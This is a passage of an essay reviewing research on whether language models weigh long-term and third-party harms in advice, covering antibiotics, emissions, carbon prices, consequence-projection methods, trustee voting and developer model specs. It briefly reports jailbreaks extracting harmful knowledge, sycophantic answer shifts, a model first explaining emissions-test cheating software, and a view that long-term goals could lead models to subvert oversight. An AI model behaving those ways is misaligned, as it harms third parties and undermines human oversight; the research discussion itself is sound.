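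No published study appears to have run this test on language models, but Japan has tried something similar with doctors. According to Live Science's *What the US could learn from Japan's incentive for responsible antibiotic use*, the government pays some doctors' clinics 800 yen (about $5) when the doctors withhold antibiotics that a patient probably doesn't need. The programme has helped to reduce unnecessary prescribing sharply. Because the payment changes the clinic's incentives but not the patient's illness, this suggests that diagnostic mistakes were not the only cause of unnecessary prescribing. However, the doctors may have responded to the money without giving resistance any more thought than before.

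### Whether chatbots bring up resistance

All these versions state the harm from resistance, but people who ask a chatbot about antibiotics may never mention it. Di Pumpo, Gualano and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on such users in *Large language models as information providers for appropriate antimicrobial use*. They wrote 16 scenarios from the point of view of ordinary people seeking advice and put them to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, and to ChatGPT and Claude in Italian. Three experts rated the replies from 1 to 5. The median for overall quality was 3 or 4, but the median for dealing with antibiotic resistance was only 1 or 1.5.

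The low scores suggest that a reply could be helpful to the user and still largely ignore resistance. However, at least a quarter of the resistance ratings for ChatGPT 4.0 in English were 4 or higher. The models were the versions available in April 2024, and the ratings measure how well a reply handled resistance, not how many replies raised it unasked. A new study could count those replies, using the kind of control already described for mentions of future people.

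Such a count should include only accurate mentions. A chatbot might tell someone to finish every course because stopping early causes resistance. Some participants in *Developing public health risk messages about antibiotic resistance using metaphors* called that idea outdated and stressed that resistance comes from antibiotic use overall. A grader who credited the warning could reward advice that leads people to take more antibiotics than they need.

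Someone with a cold hardly needs to hear about resistance, because it is enough to know that antibiotics don't work on viruses. Most replies in the test on viral infections said this, although few warned against self-medication. Resistance is more relevant when a parent asks about antibiotics for a child's mild ear infection, which usually clears up without treatment. Antibiotics might shorten the pain slightly, so a reply that discusses only the child's comfort leaves out resistance, which is one of the main reasons to wait.

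## Emissions and environmental advice

Like antibiotic resistance, greenhouse gas emissions are a side effect of people doing something else, such as heating a house or visiting a relative. A model could give green answers to every question in a survey, advise people well when they ask how to cut their emissions, and still plan a family's holiday without mentioning the emissions from the flights. Researchers have measured models' environmental attitudes much more thoroughly than their advice, and have hardly tested what models bring up unasked.

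### Green attitudes in a questionnaire

In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 models questions from a German government survey of environmental awareness, which 2,552 people had answered in 2024. Seven items measure concern, such as whether the respondent is angry that Germany is missing its climate targets. Another ten measure what the researchers call cognition, meaning opinions about the environment rather than factual knowledge. The researchers excluded eight other models that failed simple factual questions or changed their answers when the options were reordered.

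Nineteen of the 31 models scored above the public average on both measures, and four scored below it on both. The differences were mostly modest, since 22 models scored within one standard deviation of the average, a range that includes about 68 percent of the German public.

Only two of the 17 items mention future generations, and the scores combine them with the other 15. Some of those 15 are about economic growth, such as whether the industrialised world has already reached its natural limits. An economist who expects growth to pay for clean energy could score low on these items and still give future generations full weight, while someone who only wants cleaner air this year could score high.

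Questions about feelings are also awkward to put to a language model. Three Claude models and GPT-4.1 scored very high on cognition but rather low on concern. This may be because they agreed that environmental protection improves people's health but tended not to report anger or worry.

The answers also depended on who seemed to be asking. Kunkel and colleagues told three models that the user was, for example, the chief financial officer of a large corporation or worked for an environmental justice group. They plotted concern against cognition, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and measured how far each model moved from its usual position. The average shift was 1.93 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.63 for Grok 4.1 and 0.74 for GPT-5.2. These shifts are large, given that the usual scores of all 31 models were between about 6 and 10.

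The researchers interpret this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. But many of the items are in the first person ("It worries me when I think about..."), so a model that has read "I am the CFO" may be predicting how that CFO would answer. That would be harmless in a survey, but it would be a serious fault if a model gave a CFO who asked about heating systems lower emissions figures than it gave an environmental campaigner. A questionnaire about attitudes cannot show whether this happens.

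### What a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost

Kunkel and colleagues also asked the models how much emitting one tonne of carbon dioxide should cost in euros, and how much economic damage it does. Most answers were between €50 and €200. The models' damage estimates tended to be higher than the prices they recommended, perhaps because "should" brought in other considerations, such as the burden on households.

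The researchers compared these answers with an official German estimate of €300. Matthey, Bünger and Eser (2024), in *Methodological Convention 3.2 for the Assessment of Environmental Costs*, give that figure for a pure time preference of 1 percent a year. At zero, which gives present and future generations equal weight, their figure is €880. They recommend that anyone who uses one figure also check the result with the other. For emissions in 2026, Umweltbundesamt's *UBA-Empfehlung zu den Klimakosten* (2026) raises the two figures to €350 and €1,000. (Umweltbundesamt is the German Environment Agency.)

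One percentage point of pure time preference therefore removes about two-thirds of the estimated damage. It is tempting to work backwards from a model's price to the rate it implies. As a rough approximation, the two 2024 figures fit a single loss of €880 that arrives in 108 years:

$$\frac{880}{1.01^{108}}\approx 300.$$

By the same formula, a price of €200 would imply a pure time preference of about 1.4 percent, and a price of €50 would imply about 2.7 percent. The implied rates would be higher if the formula allowed for damage spread over many dates, because discounting reduces early damage less. Most of the models would then be more short-sighted than the median economist surveyed by Nesje and colleagues, whose rate was 0.5 percent.

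However, a model could give a low price for reasons that have nothing to do with discounting:

- It may have repeated a market price. Eleven models answered €100 or less, close to the average of €73.43 at the European Union's permit auctions in 2025. That price depends on how many permits governments issue, so a model can quote it without considering future damage at all.
- It may have added up losses in plain money. The agency gives more weight to losses in poor countries, so that €1 lost where incomes are a fiftieth of Germany's counts as €50. Without that adjustment, an equally patient model would arrive at a lower price.
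- It may have assumed less damage. The agency's own estimate covers only farming, deaths from heat, energy use in buildings and sea-level rise. According to Umweltbundesamt's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, including effects such as extreme weather, conflict and tipping points would probably raise the estimate at least tenfold.
- It may handle large numbers badly. When Kunkel and colleagues asked about investment in ecosystems, the same model's answer could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question was in billions or trillions.

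The models' prices for nitrogen pollution also suggest that discounting is not the main explanation. They ranged from a few euros to thousands of euros per tonne, whereas the agency's average is about €107,000. Nitrogen compounds in the air damage the health of people alive now, so even a model that heavily discounts future harm should price them highly. The models may have lacked the official estimates or misinterpreted the question.

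A price in the models' range may not be too low, either. New York State's price of $125 is within that range and uses a discount rate that most of the economists in the same survey would accept. Kunkel and colleagues warn against reading too much into the prices. To estimate a model's discount rate, a researcher would have to give it the damage that a tonne does in each decade, already adjusted for people's incomes, and ask for the total in today's euros. The answer would then depend only on how much weight the model gives to later decades.

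### Advice for people who ask

Kunkel and colleagues also tested advice directly by asking models, for example, how many flights a person should take each year and how much meat to eat each week, then converting the answers into emissions. Depending on the model, following the recommendations would save anywhere from less than one tonne to about five tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

These savings depend on how the person lives now. An electric car reduces emissions if it replaces a petrol car, but not if its owner used to cycle everywhere. A good adviser would ask about this, but the models had to give a single number.

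Hamish van der Ven and colleagues at the University of British Columbia asked four chatbots open questions about nine environmental problems, including climate change, water scarcity and marine plastic. Three researchers separately put 14 prompts about each problem to ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude-Instant and Claude 2, which gave them 1,512 answers to check for bias (Anthropocene, *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions*, 2025). These models are now several generations old, but the newer ones in this study were as biased as the older ones.

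The chatbots tended to recommend modest changes, such as cleaner technology, public awareness and education. Van der Ven writes in UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?* that the chatbots avoided more radical ideas, such as rethinking endless economic growth. They also blamed governments far more often than businesses or financial organisations, even though one prompt asked them to "name some names".

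Van der Ven argues that such cautious remedies are far too slow to prevent environmental crises. But cautious advice may be better if people are more likely to follow it. Suppose one policy would cut a country's emissions by 5 percent and has a 50 percent chance of adoption, while another would cut them by 60 percent but has a 2 percent chance. The expected cut is 2.5 percent for the first and 1.2 percent for the second, so a model that recommended the first would not be neglecting the future.

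Academic disciplines also do not fully agree on which climate policy instruments are best, according to *Comparing advice on climate policy*, which considers chatbots as a source of such advice. So a chatbot that leaves out a radical proposal has not necessarily departed from a consensus.

A modest change can have a large effect. *What can large language models do for sustainable food?* (2025) estimates that a restaurant menu designed with OpenAI's o1-preview and an optimisation program would cut emissions from diners' choices by 79 percent while keeping diners just as satisfied with the options. Use of animals rose by 3.5 percent, although this could be due to chance. The result shows how much a model can do when someone gives it the goal of reducing emissions, but a caterer who asked only for a popular menu might get a very different one.

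This defence works less well for awareness campaigns. Van der Ven says there is overwhelming evidence that public awareness does not work as a solution to problems like climate change. If so, these campaigns achieve little, however likely a government is to adopt them. A fuel standard is also incremental, but it can directly reduce emissions.

What a chatbot should include also depends on the question. A homeowner who wants to reduce the climate impact of their heating needs advice about insulation, not proposals to end economic growth. A student who asks what solutions people have proposed should also hear about the radical ones and the objections to them. When someone asks who is responsible for emissions, leaving out investors could hide a practical option, because a person choosing a pension fund can avoid some companies but has little influence over a foreign government.

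### Emissions that nobody asked about

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 22 models across 20 categories of risk, using ordinary prompts and five types of jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's safeguards. Its environmental category covers the effects of AI on ecosystems, energy use and the flow of information, but may not test whether models raise environmental harms themselves.

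Jailbreaks had an especially strong effect in the environmental and science ethics categories. When a request looked like academic research or an attempt to make a process more efficient, several models revealed specialist knowledge that could cause real harm. This is a serious weakness, but it concerns requests that a model should refuse. Someone who asks for the cheapest boiler has no harmful aim, so the model should help them and mention the emissions if they are large enough to matter.

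Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of such requests in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*. They gave 30 everyday tasks to 100 people in the United States and to six models from 2024 or earlier, running each task 100 times per model. One task was to choose a flight from a list that showed each option's carbon dioxide emissions, and another was to suggest how to travel between two cities. On every task, including these two, at least some of the models differed significantly from the people.

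The flight task states the emissions, so it cannot show whether a model would have looked them up. The question about travelling between cities comes closer to testing whether a model takes emissions into account unprompted, but a model might suggest the train because it is cheaper or arrives in the city centre. The researchers also required answers in a format that a program could read, which left little room for an unrequested remark about emissions.

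The same study suggests that models may be less likely than people to spend more of a user's money to support values other than a low price. About three-quarters of the people paid 11 percent more to buy a fruit basket from a farmers' market instead of a chain store, while most of the models rarely did. The task was not about emissions, and local fruit does not always have lower emissions. But an assistant that usually buys the cheaper product will tend to ignore environmental harm that the price doesn't include, regardless of its survey answers.

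No published test appears to have recorded how often models mention emissions or depletion without being asked when they give advice about travel, diet, purchases or engineering. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) instead examines whether models stick to ecologically sound decisions under pressure.

The evidence on this point is therefore far weaker than the evidence on attitudes, which covers 31 models and a national survey of people. The attitude scores are also a poor substitute, because even within the questionnaire, models' concern and cognition scores were only weakly related to the prices they put on pollution, such as a tonne of carbon dioxide. A model's concern score is probably an even weaker predictor of whether it will consider emissions when someone asks for a cheap boiler.

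A better test would start with ordinary requests that have very different effects on emissions. The table uses invented but realistic quantities. It values them at €100 a tonne, which is in the middle of the range most models gave, and at the agency's two figures for 2026.

| Decision | Extra carbon dioxide | At €100 a tonne | At €350 | At €1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving five kilometres instead of cycling | 1 kg | €0.10 | €0.35 | €1 |
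| Taking a short flight instead of the train | 300 kg | €30 | €105 | €300 |
| Installing a gas boiler instead of a heat pump, over 20 years | 40 tonnes | €4,000 | €14,000 | €40,000 |

The flight emits only 100 kg more than the train, but the table multiplies this by three. Umweltbundesamt recommends that multiplier when there is no better figure, because burning fuel at high altitude does more damage.

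At all of these prices, the boiler's emissions are worth mentioning and the drive's are not. So in many everyday cases, a researcher can judge whether a model should have mentioned emissions without settling the dispute about discounting. The weight given to later welfare could still change the advice about the flight. If the flight is €80 cheaper than the train, the saving is larger than the damage from emissions at €100 a tonne but smaller at €350.

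The short drive could serve as the control. A useful mention should give the rough size of the emissions or suggest a practical alternative. Chatbots would miss the larger harm if they discussed the climate whenever someone mentioned flying but not when someone replaced a boiler.

Researchers should score emissions and depletion separately, because advice can reduce one and worsen the other. If the Kansas farmer asks which pump to buy, a model might recommend an electric one powered by solar panels. That would cut diesel emissions, but it would also make each extra hour of pumping almost free, which could drain the aquifer faster.

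Some AI assistants now carry out tasks as well as give advice. An assistant that books a trip may send the user only a confirmation, and a warning about emissions would then be too late. Researchers studying these systems would have to record which trip the assistant booked and whether it offered the user a lower-emission option before it paid.

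## Making a model weigh the long term

An assistant can offer a lower-emission trip only if it considers the emissions before it books. Researchers have already found ways to push a model's choices towards the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this by adjusting a small model's internal states, and Piatti and colleagues did it by adding a sentence about what would happen if everybody overfished. Both methods can change how much weight a model gives to a later loss, but neither would help it find a loss the request doesn't mention, such as the water missing from the Kansas farmer's question.

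### Projecting what the advice would cause

Sun and colleagues made the search for consequences a separate step. Their method works like this:

1. A model answers the request as usual.
2. A projecting model, which can be the same one, lists events that could follow if someone acted on the answer, then events that could follow from those. It rates each event's likelihood and severity, and estimates whether it would happen within days, months or years.
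3. The search stops at a set depth, or when every new event is unlikely. Only the events that rank highest for likelihood and severity go forward.
4. For each of these events, the projecting model names groups of people it would affect, such as small business owners or rural communities, and describes their likely concerns.
5. The first model receives all this as feedback and rewrites its answer.

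In the farmer's case, cheaper night-time pumping might lead to longer pumping hours, which might in turn lower the water in the neighbours' wells. The neighbours would then appear in step 4 even though the farmer never mentioned them. The search is slow because, if every event leads to three others, four levels contain 120 events. Sun and colleagues therefore also trained models on the rewritten answers so they could give similar answers without the search.

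The method suits harms that one answer causes by itself. One farm's extra pumping would probably get a low severity rating and drop out in step 3, even if a thousand farms doing the same would ruin the aquifer. Asking in step 2 what would happen if every farmer got this advice might fix that. The depth limit also works like $H$ in the formula by Kanwal and colleagues, since consequences beyond it count for nothing.

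The researchers tested the method on 100 harmless-looking requests about subjects such as education, workplaces and relationships, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and people checked. The method was over 20 percent better than the alternatives at recognising which requests were risky, but this doesn't show whether the advice improved. Annotators also saw a language model's draft of each request's possible long-term consequences before labelling it, so the labels may favour the method, which writes similar drafts.

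Sun and colleagues compared whole answers on three older safety benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge. Using the projections, an "uncensored" version of Vicuna, a small open model, won 52 to 95 percent of its comparisons with three other techniques. But many requests in those benchmarks are openly harmful, so a model could win by refusing more firmly, without considering long-term effects. When GPT-4o-mini played both roles, it won only 50 to 55 percent of its comparisons on the benchmark with the most convoluted requests. Nobody appears to have published a test of the method on a leading model of 2026, which might gain less because it already predicts more of the consequences.

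In one case study, an engineer asked for software that would detect an emissions test and temporarily adjust the engine to pass it, as Volkswagen's cars did. The first answer explained how to build it. The projecting model then predicted an official investigation and a public outcry, and the revised answer strongly advised against building it. The researchers had removed names and dates from the request, but GPT-4o-mini had almost certainly read about the scandal in training, so the prediction may reflect recall more than foresight.

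The revised answer also stressed the legal and reputational risks of cheating. Those risks fall mainly on the company, whereas the extra exhaust harms people who breathe it. Both are reasons not to cheat. But for a farmer who can legally pump as much as they like and will never face an investigation, only the harm to others would be a reason to hold back.

Good feedback does not guarantee a good revision. When a user asked how long a cousin should wait in the car during a robbery, the projections correctly identified the people at risk. The revised answer urged the user to reconsider, but also recommended keeping the wait as short as possible.

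### Voting for someone's future self

Another approach is to give the model a formula that already includes the later years. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay and colleagues used a distinction from political theory between delegates, who vote as the people they represent would, and trustees, who vote for what they judge to be in those people's interests. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, and four models from OpenAI and Anthropic voted on behalf of each person in both roles.

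As a delegate, the model predicted the person's vote from the biography. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how well off the person would be if the policy passed, in each of six five-year periods, and did the same for the policy failing. The total for each outcome was

$$U(\alpha)=\sum_{t=0}^{5}\alpha^{t}u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the score for period $t$, and the vote went to the outcome with the higher total. With $\alpha$ at 1, all thirty years count equally. With $\alpha$ at 0.78, which is a discount rate of about 5 percent a year, the last period counts for a little under a third of the first.

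A simpler version used just two scores for each outcome:

$$U(\alpha)=\alpha\,u_{\text{short}}+(1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{long}}.$$

Here a high $\alpha$ means impatience, the opposite of its meaning in the first formula. One of the imaginary voters is Maria, a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. Claude scored universal healthcare at 55 for her in the short term and 70 in the long term, and scored going without it at 75 and 50. If the long term gets 20 percent of the weight, the totals are 58 with the policy and 70 without, so the vote is no. At 80 percent they are 67 and 55, so the vote is yes, and the change happens at exactly 50 percent.

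The four models' average support for limits on carbon emissions rose from 75 percent when they acted as delegates to nearly 100 percent when they acted as trustees who gave most weight to the long term. Reversing the wording made little difference. As trustees, the models still voted against leaving emissions unrestricted in 85 to 100 percent of cases.

On ten contested policies, such as the minimum wage and immigration, the researchers also asked each model for its own position, without any voter in mind. Long-term trustees agreed with that position more often than delegates did:

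| Votes that matched the model's own position | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independent voters, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |

The same pull could explain the result on carbon, because all four models already favoured carbon limits by default. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to test policies on which a model's default position differs from the experts'.

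Moving from delegate to trustee also changes both how much the later years count and whether the model goes by a person's opinions or their welfare. Another of the imaginary Republicans, Margaret, is in poor health and supports her family. GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a state pension for everyone over 65. As a trustee, it scored the pension higher for her in both the short term and the long term, so she gets a yes vote at any $\alpha$, and the change comes entirely from judging her welfare instead of her opinions.

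Some of the welfare scores are doubtful. As a trustee, GPT-4o-mini voted to raise tariffs in 97 percent of cases, but also voted to keep them low in nearly every case. The researchers suspect that this model wasn't capable enough to produce reliable scores.

The formula also leaves out future people, because every score is for the voter's own well-being. This makes the near-unanimous vote for carbon limits rather odd, since 20 of the 100 voters are 65 or older and many of them would not live to see much of the benefit. The models may have scored the policy as good for these voters because they rated it as good in general. To include people born after 2050, the researchers would have to score those people's well-being separately and decide how much weight to give it relative to the voter's.

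### AI advice and the user's own patience

Far-sighted advice still has to influence its reader, who may become less patient simply because an AI wrote it. *Time is shrinking in the eye of AI* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that people associate AI with fast processing, which makes delays feel longer to them.

*Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* (Petrova, 2026) describes one experiment in which participants imagined asking either a human travel specialist or a chatbot for holiday advice. Everyone waited twenty seconds for a reply, then chose between a $30 rebate at once and $35 in four weeks. Those waiting for the chatbot were more likely to take the $30 and reported that four weeks felt further away. Turning down the extra $5 means giving up a return of about 17 percent in four weeks, so the experiment measures impatience over a very short period.

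The effect disappeared when the reply came instantly, when the researchers said the computer would take extra time to analyse the data, or when they gave the delay as a calendar date such as October 17 instead of "one month". Research on meditation gives the mechanism some support. Errmann, Seo and colleagues report in *Slowing Time, Shaping the Future* that mindfulness makes time seem to pass more slowly for people and makes them more willing to wait.

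An altered sense of time doesn't always lead to worse decisions. Participants who got car loan options from a computer preferred shorter loans with higher monthly payments, which usually cost less in interest overall. In 2022, customers of LendingTree, a website that uses an algorithm to select loans, also chose shorter loans than the industry average. Petrova notes that these customers may have cared more about price than people who borrow elsewhere.

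These experiments concern rebates and loans, so they are weak evidence about how people weigh a loss of water in thirty years. Chatbots that reason before they reply have also made waiting common, which could either trigger the effect more often or weaken the belief that computers are fast. Still, the result on dates suggests that giving the year is a simple precaution. Telling someone that a well will probably run dry "around 2056" may work better than saying "in thirty years". A researcher could easily test this with farmers.

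### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both address consequences that a user has overlooked. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Anthropic's model to give weight to a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. If Claude disagrees with what a user wants, it can voice its concerns but should then respect the user's choice.

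That deference covers decisions "within their own life and purview". Cashing in a pension is such a decision, but pumping from an aquifer that other farms share is only partly one. The constitution also separates the people whose instructions Claude should follow from those whose interests it should weigh, such as third parties. Neighbours and later residents belong in the second group. Anthropic also wants Claude to preserve important structures of society and to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. The audit memo raises this kind of concern, although no single memo would look like a seizure of power.

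Askell and colleagues give a programming example that comes close to a rule about when to mention problems unprompted. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants working code, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices without necessarily fixing them. Similarly, a farmer who asks for cheap irrigation probably wants a farm that still has water later. The analogy is weaker when the loss would fall on someone else, because the farmer may not want to prevent it.

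They also give a reason not to train in a fixed rule such as "always mention future generations", which is that training on even a narrow rule can have broad effects. For instance, a model that always had to recommend professional help might learn that it is the kind of system that cares more about covering itself than about helping people. Requiring a paragraph on sustainability could have the same effect.

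OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care, another of the five, means attending to the circumstances of those affected.

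*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages that limit how a model should weigh the long term. OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences" and to raise them when appropriate. But a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" would be replacing human judgment with its own. Under this guidance, a model should tell a county that its plan would empty the aquifer by 2060, and leave the decision to the county. Staying silent would not protect anyone's right to choose, because people in 2060 cannot decide how to use water that is already gone.

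The revision also lets users explicitly override a principle on controlling and communicating side effects, which previously only OpenAI could change. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but it may make little practical difference. The change matters most for assistants that carry out tasks, because a user could tell one to book the cheapest trip and skip the messages about what else the booking involves.

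A model can give far-sighted advice without having long-term goals; for example, it can forecast the water level in 2060 without having a goal for what that level should be. The procedure by Sun and colleagues requires only a forecast and a rewritten answer. Some people still worry that developers who want far-sighted advice will end up with models that have long-term goals. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Claude's new constitution*, reports the view that training models to have such goals makes it easier for them to conclude that they should subvert human oversight for the greater good. The risk is greater when developers reward a model for what eventually happens, because it could then get more reward by influencing events or people.

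### Long-range forecasts go wrong

Critics of far-sighted advice can fairly say that nobody knows what will happen in thirty years. A chain of four events, each 80 percent likely to follow from the last, has only a 41 percent chance of happening in full. With eight events, the chance falls to 17 percent.

Sun and colleagues provide some evidence that models struggle with such chains. Of the errors they found in their projections, 71.6 percent were causal inconsistencies and only 5.4 percent concerned timing. These figures don't show how often a projection is wrong. But a model that gets causes wrong could invent a harm or recommend a remedy that fails, like the efficient nozzles that led Kansas farmers to pump more water. The researchers also acknowledge that their method doesn't properly model uncertainty. Rating an event's likelihood as low, medium or high is too crude for a decision about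 money.

But many delayed harms don't depend on a long chain of events. If water levels in southwest Kansas keep falling at their recent average rate, they will drop by about 50 feet in thirty years. If the decline slows by half, they will still drop by about 25 feet. Either estimate is useful to a farmer, who may otherwise plan as if the water level will stay the same.

The objection is much stronger against predictions about how society will react. In the emissions case, the chain of events continued through an investigation and a public outcry to greater public trust in transparent emissions control. A model that included this increase in trust in its advice would be guessing. A sensible rule would let a model mention a distant harm when it follows from a measured trend or a well-understood process, and ask it to give a range for its estimate. Where the forecast is poor, the model can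 suggest steps that keep options open, such as leasing new equipment for two years before buying it.

Researchers could check whether models forecast accurately enough for this. They could give a model a well's water levels up to 2015 and ask it to predict the level in 2025, using private records that the model cannot have seen in training. A good forecast should at least be more accurate than extending the earlier trend.

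### The user asked for something else

A farmer who asks for the cheapest way to water corn may not want an explanation of hydrology. *Position*, by Anderson and colleagues, cites evidence that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance and make people use a system less. It proposes an optional mode that puts users' long-term well-being ahead of their immediate approval. Users would choose whether the model acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The model would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could always overrule it.

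Anderson and colleagues think models need to be trained differently to weigh the long term. Currently, people compare replies and pick the one they prefer, so training rewards replies that please someone now, regardless of what happens afterwards. They suggest asking volunteers days or weeks later whether they regret a decision or have made progress towards a goal. That could help with a quarrel or a bad career move, but a follow-up within weeks is far too early to show how a decision affected an aquifer.

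An optional mode is a good answer to paternalism when users would harm only themselves, but it works badly when they would harm others. A farmer who picked the concierge mode would be switching off the warning about the wells of neighbours who have not agreed to this. *Position* recognises this gap and calls for added constraints on harm to other people. A reasonable default would be for the model, in every mode, to mention a large harm to others once, in a sentence, and then help with the request. If the farmer replies that they know about the water and want only the prices, the model should drop the subject.

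The charge of paternalism is justified when a model changes its help without telling the user. Suppose a farmer asks a chatbot for a list of pumps, and it leaves off the cheapest one because that pump would encourage more pumping. The farmer would get a false picture of the market and have no chance to disagree. Listing the pump with a note about its effect on the water level respects the farmer more and may protect the aquifer just as well.

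### The long term can carry the model's politics

An appeal to the long term can also make a political preference sound like foresight. When the models in *From Delegates to Trustees* acted as trustees, they voted to increase immigration on behalf of up to 100 percent of the imaginary citizens, depending on the model, although experts have reached no consensus on it. The votes cast on behalf of Republicans and people on low incomes changed most. On policies where experts largely agree, the share of Republicans' votes that matched the experts rose from 68 to 87 percent, so the same shift may have helped some voters and misrepresented others.

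The universal pension shows how a bias and a narrow formula can combine. All four models supported it for at least 98 percent of voters when they gave most weight to the long term. A state pension benefits the future self of someone who will receive it, but later taxpayers may bear part of the cost, and the formula counts only the voter's welfare. An adviser who called the pension the far-sighted choice would be taking one side of a dispute about public debt.

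Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that only about 0.01 percent of American conversations on Claude.ai ask whom or what to vote for. About 5.75 percent touch on politics, public policy or social issues. So if a bias does harm, most of that harm will come through ordinary help with research and policy, where users may be less alert to bias than when they ask for a recommendation.

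The best safeguard is to keep the forecast separate from the recommendation. People in both parties can check a claim that a plan would lower the water table by 50 feet, and accept it while disagreeing about what to do. But a model can still be biased in which consequences it mentions. A test for this would use requests about policies whose long-term effects worry different parties, such as a debt-funded tax cut, a debt-funded pension increase and a new coal plant. A model that mentioned future generations for only one side's policies would be biased, even if every forecast was accurate.

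Asking a second chatbot may not help, because all four models took the same position by default on seven of the ten contested policies. A council that wants a second opinion on its fifty-year plan would do better to show the plan's opponents the forecast and ask them what it leaves out.
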